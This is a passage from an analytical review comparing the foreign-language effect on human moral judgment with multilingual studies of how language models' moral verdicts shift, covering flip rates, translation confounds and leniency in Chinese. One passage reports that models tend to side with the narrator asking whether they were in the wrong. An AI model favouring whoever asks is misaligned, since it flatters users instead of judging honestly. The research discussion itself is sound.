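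A study with 30 people per group would also overestimate the effect whenever it found a significant one, because a difference has to be about 22 points to reach significance, twice the true difference in this example. If journals mostly publish significant results, early estimates will be too high.

Exaggeration of this kind cannot explain the result of the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, which tested 725 students and reported an effect of 26 points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 32. The effect may really have been larger under those conditions, or the classrooms may have differed.

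The German studies fall between these extremes. The first, with groups of 36 and 28 people, was too small to reliably detect even a rise from 18 to 44 percent on one dilemma. The second gave the standard dilemmas to 124 people, enough to detect a rise that large but not one from 20 to 33 percent. Averaged over its four dilemmas, acceptance of harm was 33 percent in German and 38 percent in English, again about what a small effect would produce. In the first study, the averages differed in the opposite direction.

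Asking each person about many dilemmas increases power, but less than recruiting new people would, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If the correlation between those answers is ρ, then m answers from one person give about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) answers from different people. With 24 dilemmas and a correlation of 0.2, for example, each person counts as about four. The 59 people who answered in Spanish in the first study by Hu and colleagues would then give about as much information as 250 people answering one dilemma each.

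That makes theirs one of the more informative null results. The upper limit of its confidence interval was an odds ratio of only 1.38, whereas the estimates from Zhu and colleagues would predict about 1.48 for the study's even mixture of personal and impersonal dilemmas. The study therefore counts against an effect of that size in fairly fluent speakers, averaged over many dilemmas, but it is compatible with the 1.34 published by Del Maschio and colleagues. It is weaker evidence about the footbridge dilemma, which was only one of the 24. The upper limit in the study by Flexas and colleagues was even lower, but it applies to early bilinguals.

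### A reasonable figure for people

If 20 percent of people accept the harm in a personal dilemma in their native language, a reasonable estimate is that about 25 to 31 percent would accept it in a foreign language they learned later and speak moderately well. The upper end is Zhu and colleagues' estimate for personal dilemmas. The lower end allows for missing studies and for Gawronski and Ng's more sceptical view. For yes-or-no answers to impersonal dilemmas, a rise of zero to three percentage points is more realistic. Highly fluent speakers may show a smaller effect in either kind of dilemma, though the meta-analyses disagree about this.

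The rise of 5 to 11 points applies only when the native rate is near 20 percent. The same odds ratios would raise a native rate of 50 percent to between 57 and 64 percent, but would raise a rate of 5 percent only to between 7 and 9 percent. Anyone comparing rate shifts between two groups should therefore check that they start from similar rates, or compare odds ratios instead.

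## Experiments that change the language in which a model is asked

Studies of language models can report flip rates, which most of the human experiments could not measure. But they seldom use the footbridge dilemma. More often, models judge whether somebody behaved badly in an everyday conflict, or whether an excuse is reasonable, and their answers don't always divide into utilitarian and deontological ones.

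### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Agarwal and colleagues tested three models from 2023 (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2) in English and six other languages. One of their four dilemmas is about Rajesh, who could rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood by hiding that he eats meat. In most of the other languages, GPT-4 gave the opposite of its English answer.

The models could answer "should", "shouldn't" or "can't decide", and the researchers listed these options in all six possible orders, five times each. Some answers seem to have depended on the order. GPT-4 gave its most common answer only half the time when asked in Hindi whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Across the three models, the most common answer's share is usually a multiple of a sixth, such as 67 or 83 percent, as we would expect if a model gave the same answer each time it saw the options in a given order.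 If the order of the options can change a verdict, a difference between two languages may have little to do with morality.

In another test, the prompt included a principle for the model to follow, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. GPT-4 gave the answer that the principle implied 93 percent of the time in English, 88 percent in Spanish, 70 percent in Chinese and 63 percent in Hindi. The test paired each principle with its opposite, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent. ChatGPT scored between 50 and 60 percent in every language, including English. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between languages reflected culture or poor performance.

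In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave the same three models the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire from the psychology of moral development. The respondent judges a dilemma, then picks the four most important of 12 considerations. Picking considerations about justice and rights, rather than self-interest or existing rules, gives a higher score. ChatGPT scored 48 in English and 26 in Hindi, the latter no better than picking at random. GPT-4's verdicts were the most consistent across languages, but its Russian verdicts tended to differ from those in the other languages.

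Both papers cited the human foreign-language effect as a motivation, but this questionnaire does not measure it. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge because the man has a right to life is appealing to the kind of principle that earns a high score. The low scores in Hindi and Swahili probably reflect weak skills in those languages. Llama 2 even answered some prompts in English that were written in Swahili or Chinese.

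The multilingual trolley study by Jin and colleagues is closer in subject to the human research. According to *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, it found that how well models' answers align with human preferences varies systematically between languages. Because the models only had to complete a sentence the researchers had begun, the results can't show what happens when a model reasons in one language or another before deciding.

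### Thirteen open models in six languages

Farid and colleagues published their study in September 2025 and later revised it with newer models. The revision includes several sizes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026, along with older models such as Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.3 (2024). All 13 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

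The researchers translated two English collections of moral cases and one Chinese collection so that all three were in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They also used a fourth collection with cases and verdicts from native speakers of each language. The models' verdicts usually matched human verdicts most closely in English.

On the cases originally in English, the same model gave different verdicts in English and Spanish 18 percent of the time, averaged over the models. The figures were 20 percent for English and Russian and 21 percent for English and Chinese. On the cases originally in Chinese, verdicts in English and Chinese differed 18 percent of the time.

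Some of these flips look more like confusion than moral disagreement. In one case, a person stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to say whether this is a valid excuse. The model accepted the excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, it rejected the excuse, reasoning that the trainer could no longer train effectively and continuing with her would be pointless, even though that is a reason to stop. In Russian, the model reasoned similarly that the break might show the trainer to be inefficient, but it accepted the excuse.

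Farid and colleagues also compared the reasoning behind the verdicts by having Llama 3.3 label the ethical theories in explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer of the 13 models. Utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in five of the six languages, with 38 to 56 percent of the total. In Hindi, deontology came first with 38 percent. They concluded that changing the language changes a model's verdicts much more than its reasoning.

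This conclusion compares the verdicts of 13 models with the reasoning of one. The strongest model may also have given more consistent verdicts than the others, which would leave less of a contrast to explain.

The prompts also told the model how to reason. For one set of cases, the prompt called it an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which option was better for overall well-being. For another, it explained deontology. Since the prompts were the same in each language apart from translation, they probably account for some of the similarity in the reasoning. They also make it hard to say how utilitarian the model would be without a suggested theory.

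The exception for Hindi is uncertain too. A human expert checked the labels on 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations, and the average error was twice as large in Hindi (0.14 against 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers report no such check for the other four languages.

Farid and colleagues checked whether models reason similarly in every language because they repeat the same English texts. They traced phrases from the responses of OLMo 2 to its training data, which is publicly searchable. Only about 3 percent of the text in its English responses matched the training documents word for word, and the overlap was similarly low in other languages. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the response, including 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. These results are evidence against simple copying from English, at least in OLMo 2, but the comparison of ethical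 theories used a different model.

Larger models did not reliably narrow the gap between languages. Within the Qwen3.5 family, agreement with human verdicts rose with size, especially in Arabic and Hindi. But the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in those two languages than some of the smaller ones.

### Changing the story and the reasoning separately

To separate input language from reasoning language, Li, Kang and De Bie tested models with both matching and mixed combinations of the two in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. In the mixed combinations, models read English stories with an instruction to reason in Chinese, or Chinese stories with an instruction to reason in English.

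The test cases were 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 cases from a Chinese collection, rewritten in the same form. In one Reddit post, a couple who lost their apartment because of their child's medical debts are staying with the wife's sister. The sister asks them to stop showering together because it makes her husband uncomfortable. With English as both the input and reasoning language, the verdict was that the sister was in the wrong, because she had imposed an unnecessary rule on guests under extreme stress. With Chinese for both, the verdict was that she was not, because homeowners can set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the English post suggests that the family is Chinese.

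Nine models, all from 2025, completed all four combinations of languages. Another four completed only the two in which the languages matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't produce separate reasoning text.

Most models were more lenient in Chinese, judging fewer people to be in the wrong. When both languages changed, nine of the 13 models became more lenient about the Reddit posts and 12 about the Chinese cases. The share of people they condemned fell by an average of about 6 percentage points for the Reddit posts and 4 for the Chinese cases. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the exceptions, condemning 45 percent of the Reddit posters in Chinese, compared with 43 percent before the change.

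The reasoning language seemed to matter more than the input language. Changing only the reasoning language moved the share of people condemned by 7.2 points on the Reddit posts and 6.9 on the Chinese cases. Changing only the input language moved it by 3.5 and 3.3 points. These figures are averages of the size of each model's shift, whether the model became harsher or more lenient.

### How many verdicts flipped

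Flip rates give a different impression. This table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed between English and Chinese:

| Model | Reddit, both languages changed | Reddit, input only | Reddit, reasoning only | Chinese cases, both languages changed | Chinese cases, input only | Chinese cases, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 32.1 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 24.1 |
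| Qwen3 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron Nano | 22.6 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 17.8 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 21.0 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 7.7 |
| Magistral Medium | 19.7 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 22.5 | 20.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 10.1 |
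| Average | 21.0 | 18.3 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 16.1 | 13.1 |

Changing the input language flipped at least as many verdicts on average as changing the reasoning language, but it moved the overall rates only half as much because its flips mostly cancelled out. By contrast, when only the reasoning language changed for the Reddit posts, 68 percent of the flips were from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong". About 13 percent of all verdicts became more lenient and 6 percent became harsher, a net shift of 7 points.

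So the language of the story makes individual verdicts less predictable, while the reasoning language also makes a model more lenient overall.

It is doubtful that changing the reasoning language shifts the rates exactly twice as much as changing the input language. The rates printed for the individual models imply average shifts of about 11 points for reasoning language and 7 for input language on the Reddit posts, and about 6 and 2 on the Chinese cases. Some of Grok's figures must also be wrong. According to one table, changing only the reasoning language moved its rate on the Reddit posts by about 19 points, but another table shows that only 12 percent of its verdicts changed, and a rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that change. Reasoning language still has the larger effect on the rates in either set of figures.

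The researchers also emphasise that four models (Claude, Grok, GLM and GPT-OSS) responded about equally to the input language and the reasoning language on the Reddit posts, but mainly to the input language on the Chinese cases. They see this as a weakness that testing on a single collection would miss. The change is large for Claude, but GLM's ratio of reasoning flips to input flips fell only from 0.84 to 0.73, which counts as a change because the researchers set the cutoff at 0.8.

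It is unclear how many of the flips are due to language. The researchers ran each combination once, using the setting that makes a model choose its most probable words. This limits random variation, but it doesn't show how often a paraphrase in the same language would change the verdict. The pattern in the table suggests that many cases were borderline. If the two changes had affected unrelated sets of Reddit posts, changing both would have flipped about 29 percent of the verdicts, but it flipped only 21 percent. The same posts tended to flip whichever language changed, and rewording the English might also have flipped some of them.

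### Checking the translations

DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts and Qwen3 translated the Chinese cases. To check the translations, the researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as numbers, then measured the similarity between each original and its translation, with 1 meaning the same representation. The average similarity was 0.71 for the Reddit posts and 0.79 for the Chinese cases. Two of the researchers, who are native Chinese speakers, also read a sample and found that the translations preserved the meaning and moral framing.

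But the translators had instructions to adapt the stories culturally where appropriate, and some of the changes were substantial. In one post, YouTube became the Chinese app Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link. In another, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" in English is "lying flat" in Chinese, slang for opting out of work and ambition. The first change might suggest that the story takes place in China, where different norms could apply. The second makes the sister-in-law sound lazier, which might make a model more likely to side with the person complaining about her.

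The researchers therefore repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate. When both languages changed, the models still became more lenient on average, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. This shift is less than half as large as the original, although Li, Kang and De Bie describe the two results as close. The difference between the shifts was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval only just included zero. The original translations may well have produced some of the leniency.

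Reasoning language still had a larger effect on the rates than input language, with an average shift of 7.8 points against 3.4. However, much of the 7.8-point average came from Ernie, whose rate moved by 28 points. The two shifts were similar in size in five of the eight models, including Claude, Grok and Qwen3.

Poor translation can't explain the effect of reasoning language by itself, because in that comparison the model reads exactly the same story both times.

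### What the instruction changes

To control the reasoning language, the researchers told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or gave it the English equivalent. This instruction assigns the model an identity as well as a language. A model playing a native Chinese speaker might give the judgments it predicts such a person would make, so the leniency could come from the role rather than the language.

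As a check, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. They compared the verdicts with those from an ordinary English prompt. Ernie's flip rate fell from 50 to 37 percent, Qwen3's from 29 to 25 percent and Claude's from 12 to 8 percent. With only 30 stories, the drops for Qwen3 and Claude probably amount to one story each. The test is too small to show how much of the effect is due to the role.

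Some models also ignored the instruction about which language to reason in. When Ernie read the Chinese cases in Chinese and was told to reason in English, it never did. Yet it condemned 44 percent of the people under that instruction, compared with 32 percent when told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the instruction shifted its verdicts by 12 percentage points without changing the reasoning language. This is a serious problem for interpreting Ernie's results, which contribute more than any other model's to the average effect.

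Without the three models that most often disobeyed (Ernie, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok), the average effect of reasoning language falls to 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 for input language. This is probably a better estimate of the typical difference between the two, although it still includes any effect of the assigned identity.

Another possible explanation is that the models reason less in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. But Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to express the same thing, so the models may have done about as much reasoning in both languages. Comparing responses with similar content and length could help settle this.

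The researchers compared how similar a model's written reasoning was in the two languages. In the quarter of Reddit cases where it was most similar, 14 percent of verdicts still flipped, compared with 19 percent overall. The flip rate dropped to 3 percent when the final explanations were also very similar. This lower figure is less informative, because a model normally explains "she was wrong" differently from "she was not wrong", so similar explanations will usually accompany the same verdict. The 14 percent figure suggests that much of the instability remains even when the reasoning looks alike.

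None of these tests reveals the language of the computation inside the model, as Li, Kang and De Bie acknowledge.

### More lenient, with similar priorities

A model could be more lenient in Chinese because it weighs moral concerns differently, or because it weighs them the same way but has a higher threshold for condemning someone. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had five language models rate how much each person in the stories emphasised six kinds of moral concern, including avoiding harm, loyalty and respect for authority. They then estimated how strongly each rating predicted a model's verdicts, as well as the model's baseline severity, which is its tendency to condemn someone when all the ratings are zero.

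The concerns had a similar order of influence on the verdicts in the two languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Baseline severity changed much more. Ernie's baseline for the Reddit posts corresponded to condemning about 55 percent of people when it read and reasoned in English, and about 28 percent when it did both in Chinese.

Li, Kang and De Bie infer that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, and compare this with the way bilingual people judge in a foreign language. That seems the best reading of the averages, but the method could miss changes in how models interpret a particular story. In the shower case, for example, the Chinese explanation gave much more weight to the authority of the household. The ratings also predict verdicts only moderately well, so other considerations could change between languages. Elsewhere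 in the paper, the researchers conclude that Chinese reasoning activates "genuinely different moral frameworks". They base this on three cases they selected because the verdict flipped and the moral ratings changed a lot, so the cases show that this can happen but not that it is typical.

The study tested only two languages, so it can't establish whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would. In the study by Farid and colleagues, models changed their answers almost as often between English and Spanish as between English and Chinese. Chinese therefore does not seem unusually disruptive, but these flip rates don't show in which language the models were more lenient. Farid and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Nair, Gressel and Achuthan, which tested ten languages and found that language significantly changed how models categorised the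 same scenarios about helping others.

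## Whether the shifts in models resemble the human effect

People and models both change some of their moral verdicts when the language changes, but that alone is a weak resemblance. A model could shift in the opposite direction from bilingual people, on different cases, or in no consistent direction. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, by Elyas Barabadi and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison so far. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had already answered in earlier studies. They thought the answers might overlap because AI systems and people using a second language may both be emotionally distant from a dilemma and so favour utilitarian answers.

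### Iranian bilinguals and two chatbots

The human answers came from four studies with 1,675 people in total. Their native language was Persian, and they read the scenarios in Persian, in English or, in two of the studies, in Arabic. One study combined the footbridge dilemma with three everyday temptations: keeping the cash from a lost wallet, lying on a résumé, and having lunch with a judge to win his favour in a case. These are the percentages who said yes:

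| | Push the man | Keep the cash | Lie on the résumé | Lunch with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian, native (257 people) | 37% | 14% | 23% | 35% |
| English, foreign (142 people) | 35% | 17% | 20% | 48% |
| Arabic, foreign (211 people) | 50% | 14% | 24% | 26% |

English made almost no difference to the footbridge dilemma, while Arabic raised acceptance by 13 points. English raised acceptance of having lunch with the judge by 13 points, while Arabic lowered it by 9. If foreignness were the cause, both foreign languages should have moved the answers the same way. Most participants were Muslim, so Arabic may have reminded them of religious rules. That might explain why fewer would have lunch with the judge, but it doesn't obviously explain why more would push a man off a bridge.

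In another of the four studies, people said whether they would take their own son off a ventilator to save five other COVID-19 patients. People reading in Persian focused more on outcomes than people reading in English, the reverse of the usual effect.

In a third study, people rated three options in each of six scenarios from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). Fewer people gave torture the lowest rating in English (23.5 percent) than in Persian (32.5 percent), and Barabadi and colleagues interpret this kind of difference as more utilitarian judgment. But in all six scenarios, people reading in English were less likely to give the lowest rating both to the first harmful option (by 12.5 percentage points on average) and to doing nothing (by 7 points). A utilitarian has no reason to be more lenient about letting people die, so these participants may have judged everything less harshly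 in English, or avoided the end of the scale.

ChatGPT and Claude said no to all four questions in the table. The researchers don't state which language they asked in. They say they gave the models the "exact same questions" in the original wording, but the original studies used three languages. The researchers most likely asked in English, since the one model refusal they quote is in English.

Whichever language was used, the table records only one answer per scenario from each model, all in that language, so it cannot show whether the models' answers shift with language. It also cannot show that the models differ from people on the footbridge scenario. Nearly two thirds of the people reading in Persian or English also said no, so a model that said no at the same rate would usually do so when asked once.

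The models' answers were not very stable either. The researchers report that ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 agreed on 82.4 percent of choices, and that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 agreed on 70.6 percent, which would fit 14 and 12 matches out of 17. They also present these figures as a check on the order of the options, so it is unclear whether the new model version or the new order changed the answers.

A better comparison would start from the distinctive features of the human effect. Research on people suggests five, although people don't show all of them reliably. People give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language. Their answers shift on the footbridge dilemma but not the switch dilemma. Which of two languages draws more utilitarian answers depends on which one is foreign to the speaker. The shift shrinks as people become more proficient in the foreign language. It also comes with weaker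 sensitivity to moral norms.

### More pushing, but not more switching

To show the basic effect, a model would have to accept sacrificing one person to save several people more often in one language than in another. None of the multilingual studies of models reports this comparison for the footbridge dilemma.

The nearest evidence comes from explanations a model wrote after prompts suggested ethical theories to it. Farid and colleagues found that utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in five languages, with Hindi as the exception. If Hindi is foreign to a model trained mostly on English, the human effect predicts more utilitarian reasoning in Hindi, but deontology was the most prominent theory there. The researchers connect this with an emphasis on duty in South Asian cultures, an explanation based on culture rather than foreignness.

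*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared ratings of moral acceptability in nine languages and found another difference in Hindi. Ratings in Hindi were consistently the most permissive across scenarios that varied in what they revealed about failing institutions. A permissive rating is not necessarily utilitarian, since someone can tolerate a breach of the rules without thinking that it does any good. The gaps between languages also depended on the scenario, and average ratings were almost identical across the nine languages in two versions of a dilemma about choosing between a relative and a better-qualified person.

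Testing the contrast between pushing and switching in the trolley cases would require giving models both dilemmas in both languages. Jin and colleagues tested by far the most languages, more than 100, but they adapted their trolley problems from the Moral Machine experiment. In each one, a car will hit one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man, and the model chooses which. The model never has to use anyone's body to stop the car, so its choices can't be used to compare pushing with switching.

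A shift can also be harder to detect in models than in people, because a model may give nearly the same answer every time. In Himmelreich's English-language experiments, GPT-4o never agreed to push the man in any of four wordings, and in two of them it agreed to pull the lever at least 99 percent of the time. With rates this close to 0 and 100 percent, a change of language could make the model more inclined to push the man or pull the lever without visibly changing how often it agrees to do either.

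A rate of zero in one language doesn't rule out a shift, since none of the Koreans tested by Costa and colleagues chose to push in Korean but a few did in English. But if a model's rate is zero in both languages, the result is hard to interpret. It would be better to choose a model and a wording that give mixed answers. Himmelreich found one wording that raised the rate of yes answers on the footbridge dilemma from 5 to 43 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 2 to 71 percent for o3-mini. Both models are now old, but a researcher could look for similar wordings with newer ones and would then have to check that the translation keeps whatever made the wording effective, because such a small change in wording could easily have a larger effect than the change of language.

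### What counts as a model's native language

The crossed comparison by Costa and colleagues was persuasive because English and Spanish had opposite effects on the two groups. To repeat it with models, a researcher would need some that are native in one language and some in another. It isn't obvious what "native" would mean here, because a model has no childhood in which it speaks only one language.

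*Histoires Morales* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model's native language is that of its developer. The researchers asked a model from Mistral, a French company, to choose between a moral and an immoral action in short stories. In 10 percent of cases, it preferred the moral action in English and the immoral one in French. Few French annotators thought that the moral norms in the stories were out of place in their culture, so the researchers suspect that the model had seen much less French than English, which would make English its stronger language.

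The best candidate for a model's native language is probably the one with the most training text, although developers often don't publish how much text they use in each language. Another candidate is the language in which the model performs best. For the models tested by Farid and colleagues, this was usually English, even on cases where native speakers of each language had supplied the verdicts. A third is the language of the human feedback used to shape the model's behaviour. This might matter most for moral questions, because the model learns from that feedback which answers people approve of. The same model could have a different native language under each definition.

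Li, Kang and De Bie tested five models from Chinese companies and eight from American and French ones, so their results allow a rough version of the crossed comparison. The table shows the percentage of people each model judged to be in the wrong, with the input language and the requested reasoning language either both English or both Chinese:

| Model | Developer | Reddit posts, English to Chinese | Change | Chinese cases, English to Chinese | Change |
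|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | Baidu (China) | 54.9 to 30.9 | −24.0 | 45.1 to 31.5 | −13.6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | 29.9 to 14.8 | −15.1 | 27.3 to 22.5 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 37.1 to 24.1 | −13.0 | 28.6 to 25.3 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 43.4 to 31.3 | −12.1 | 31.4 to 26.8 | −4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu (China) | 35.3 to 40.9 | +5.6 | 40.4 to 31.4 | −9.0 |
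| Magistral Medium | Mistral (France) | 46.3 to 38.5 | −7.8 | 35.6 to 31.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 46.0 to 38.6 | −7.4 | 29.8 to 24.4 | −5.4 |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia (US) | 27.5 to 21.5 | −6.0 | 18.1 to 31.8 | +13.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 34.4 to 28.8 | −5.6 | 31.1 to 28.1 | −3.0 |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI (US) | 33.0 to 28.8 | −4.2 | 32.5 to 28.5 | −4.0 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI (US) | 32.2 to 34.2 | +2.0 | 27.5 to 24.7 | −2.8 |
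| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic (US) | 42.7 to 44.8 | +2.1 | 34.5 to 32.1 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google (US) | 51.5 to 61.0 | +9.5 | 42.1 to 37.3 | −4.8 |

Four of the five Chinese models condemned fewer people in Chinese than in English on the Reddit posts, and all five did on the Chinese cases. The shift toward leniency in Chinese was also larger in the Chinese models than in the Western ones, averaging 12 points versus 2 on the Reddit posts and 7 versus 2 on the Chinese cases. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if models became more lenient in a foreign language, assuming that Chinese is native to the Chinese models and English to the Western ones.

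Without o4-mini and Gemini, which did not reason in Chinese when told to, the average fall among the Western models is 5 points on the Reddit posts and 1 point on the Chinese cases. Both are still smaller than the average falls among the Chinese models. GLM is the only Chinese model that was more lenient in English, and only on the Reddit posts.

So if a model's native language is taken to be its developer's, there is no sign of a reversal. If English is instead native to all 13 models because it dominates their training, the general leniency in Chinese fits the human pattern. But then the study has no native Chinese models, much like an experiment that tested only English speakers reading Spanish, and the leniency could come from something about Chinese rather than from its being a foreign language.

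Translation is easier to rule out as an alternative explanation. The Reddit posts were originally in English and the other cases in Chinese, yet most models were more lenient in Chinese on both sets. If reading a translation made models lenient, they should have been more lenient in English on the Chinese cases.

### Does the shift shrink with proficiency?

When Agarwal and colleagues asked whether models have a foreign-language effect of their own, they noted that greater proficiency weakens the effect in people. If a model resembled people in this respect, its moral judgments would shift less in languages it handles well, and would shift less in successive versions as they improved in a language.

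Farid and colleagues scored how well models' verdicts agreed with those of native speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Using these scores to measure proficiency would be circular because they are based on moral verdicts, so a model that understood Hindi perfectly but judged differently in it would also get a low score. A proper test needs a separate measure of how well the model understands the language, such as questions about the facts of each story.

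To resemble the human effect, a model would need to show a consistent shift towards utilitarian answers that gets smaller as its proficiency in the language rises. A falling flip rate alone would not show this, because a model that reads a language badly will give more haphazard verdicts in it, which raises its flip rate even if it has no tendency towards either answer.

The Chinese companies' models provide slight evidence in the opposite direction. They were probably trained on at least as much Chinese text as the Western models, yet they shifted more. However, Li, Kang and De Bie did not measure proficiency, and the models differ in many other ways.

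People who are proficient in a second language also have experiences of using it that a model's training doesn't obviously supply. Nebrija University's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* describes research in Cyprus, where English isn't an official language but many people use it in education and tourism. The researchers suggest that intense daily exposure to a second language affects moral decisions. People's exposure includes arguments, friendships and jobs, while a model mostly gets more text, which might improve its comprehension without having the same effect on its moral judgment.

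### Are norms weaker, or just different?

A researcher could test for this mark by giving a language model all four versions of the CNI dilemmas in two languages and comparing its sensitivity to norms (N) between them. The multilingual studies of models have not done this, so they offer only indirect evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had difficulty following stated principles in Hindi. This could reflect weaker sensitivity to norms or just poor comprehension. If the cause were poor comprehension, GPT-4 would also have difficulty following a principle of maximising the total good.

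Farid and colleagues analysed 264,897 decisions on translated cases to see whether the moral language in a story affected a model's verdict. They used lists of words associated with five moral values. In English, Chinese and Russian, models were more likely to permit the act when the story contained words about care or fairness, and less likely when it contained words about loyalty, authority or sanctity.

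Some of these associations changed direction outside English. Words about loyalty were strongly associated with permission in Hindi, as were words about authority in Spanish. This looks more like a different set of norms than a weaker one, because if the norms had only weakened, all the associations should be closer to zero.

However, it may not be a real set of norms. The researchers had translated the word lists from English, and a word can lose its moral meaning in translation. In a separate analysis, they compared the models' verdicts on cases from native speakers with moral values measured in people who speak each language. The associations were sparse and inconsistent, and how much people valued care was not significantly associated with the verdicts in any of the six languages.

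The analysis by Li, Kang and De Bie also gives little support to the idea that the models became less sensitive to norms. Most of the change between English and Chinese was in the models' baseline severity, and the moral concerns kept roughly the same order of importance. A person who changed this way would blame people less often whatever they had done, whereas a person who became less sensitive to norms would distinguish less between acts that a norm forbids and acts that it requires. Their cases don't vary the norm while keeping the rest of the story the same, so they can't fully separate these two possibilities.

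### Leniency about everyday conduct

Li, Kang and De Bie compare models to bilinguals, arguing that people reasoning in a non-native language also shift toward "more lenient outcomes". They call the analogy imperfect because models aren't bilingual speakers. Of the four works they cite in support, three are about whether people accept sacrificing someone for the greater good. In the fourth, Geipel and colleagues tested the trolley cases, the lost wallet and the crying baby.

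It is hard to predict whether someone who became more lenient about everything would accept the push in the footbridge dilemma, because she would find it easier to excuse both killing one person and letting five die. The Iranian ratings, for example, were less severe in English about both harming and doing nothing, so they show leniency without an obvious utilitarian direction.

Li, Kang and De Bie could have found a closer parallel in Geipel and colleagues' other paper from 2015, in which people judged harmless taboo acts and everyday violations less severely in a foreign language. Both studies are about blame, and the judge doesn't have to weigh one life against five in either.

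Even this likeness is limited, because the two kinds of study asked about different people's conduct. Participants in the human study judged acts by others, such as a man who eats his dead dog. In the Reddit posts and the rewritten Chinese cases, the narrator asks whether they were in the wrong. Models tend to side with the person asking. Even in English, the average model condemned 40 percent of the Reddit posters, while Reddit's readers had condemned 54 percent. If a model sides with the narrator more readily in Chinese, it will appear more lenient even though it judges the conduct the same way. Rewriting the stories in the third person would help to test whether this happens.

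In a quarrel, being lenient towards one side can mean being harsh towards the other, a trade-off that doesn't arise in judging a man who eats his dog. When the model changed its verdict in Chinese about the couple who showered together, it excused the hosts but was stricter with the guests.

The human effect isn't uniform across everyday dilemmas either. Nebrija University describes a follow-up study in which 160 Spanish–English bilinguals decided whether to confess to a partner that they had cheated and whether to report their best friend's crime to the police. The foreign-language effect appeared only in the dilemma about the friend, perhaps because it involves breaking the law.

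### Similar behaviour and similar causes

A model could show all five marks for reasons unrelated to those in people. If weaker emotion causes the human effect, a model has no clear counterpart to that cause. It has no skin response to measure, and any rating it gave of its own distress would be text that might also vary between languages. Barabadi and colleagues suggest that models and second-language users are both emotionally distant. This overlooks that people are more distant in one language than in another, whereas a model that lacks emotions would lack them in every language.

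One could reply that models learn emotional associations from text, and that these might be weaker in languages with less training text. A study of GPT-3.5, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), makes a related suggestion about framing effects. The researchers described a medicine in positive or negative terms and asked how effective it was on a seven-point scale. The model answered 5 in all 11 positive trials and 4 in all 11 negative ones, while people averaged 5.2 and 4.6.

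In people, the framing effect seems to disappear in a non-native language, and the usual explanation is greater emotional and cognitive distance. Researchers have also proposed that part of the effect comes from patterns and associations in language, which may have more influence in a native language. A model could share this cause without feeling anything. If so, framing and emotional descriptions of the man on the bridge should both affect the model less in languages with less training data.

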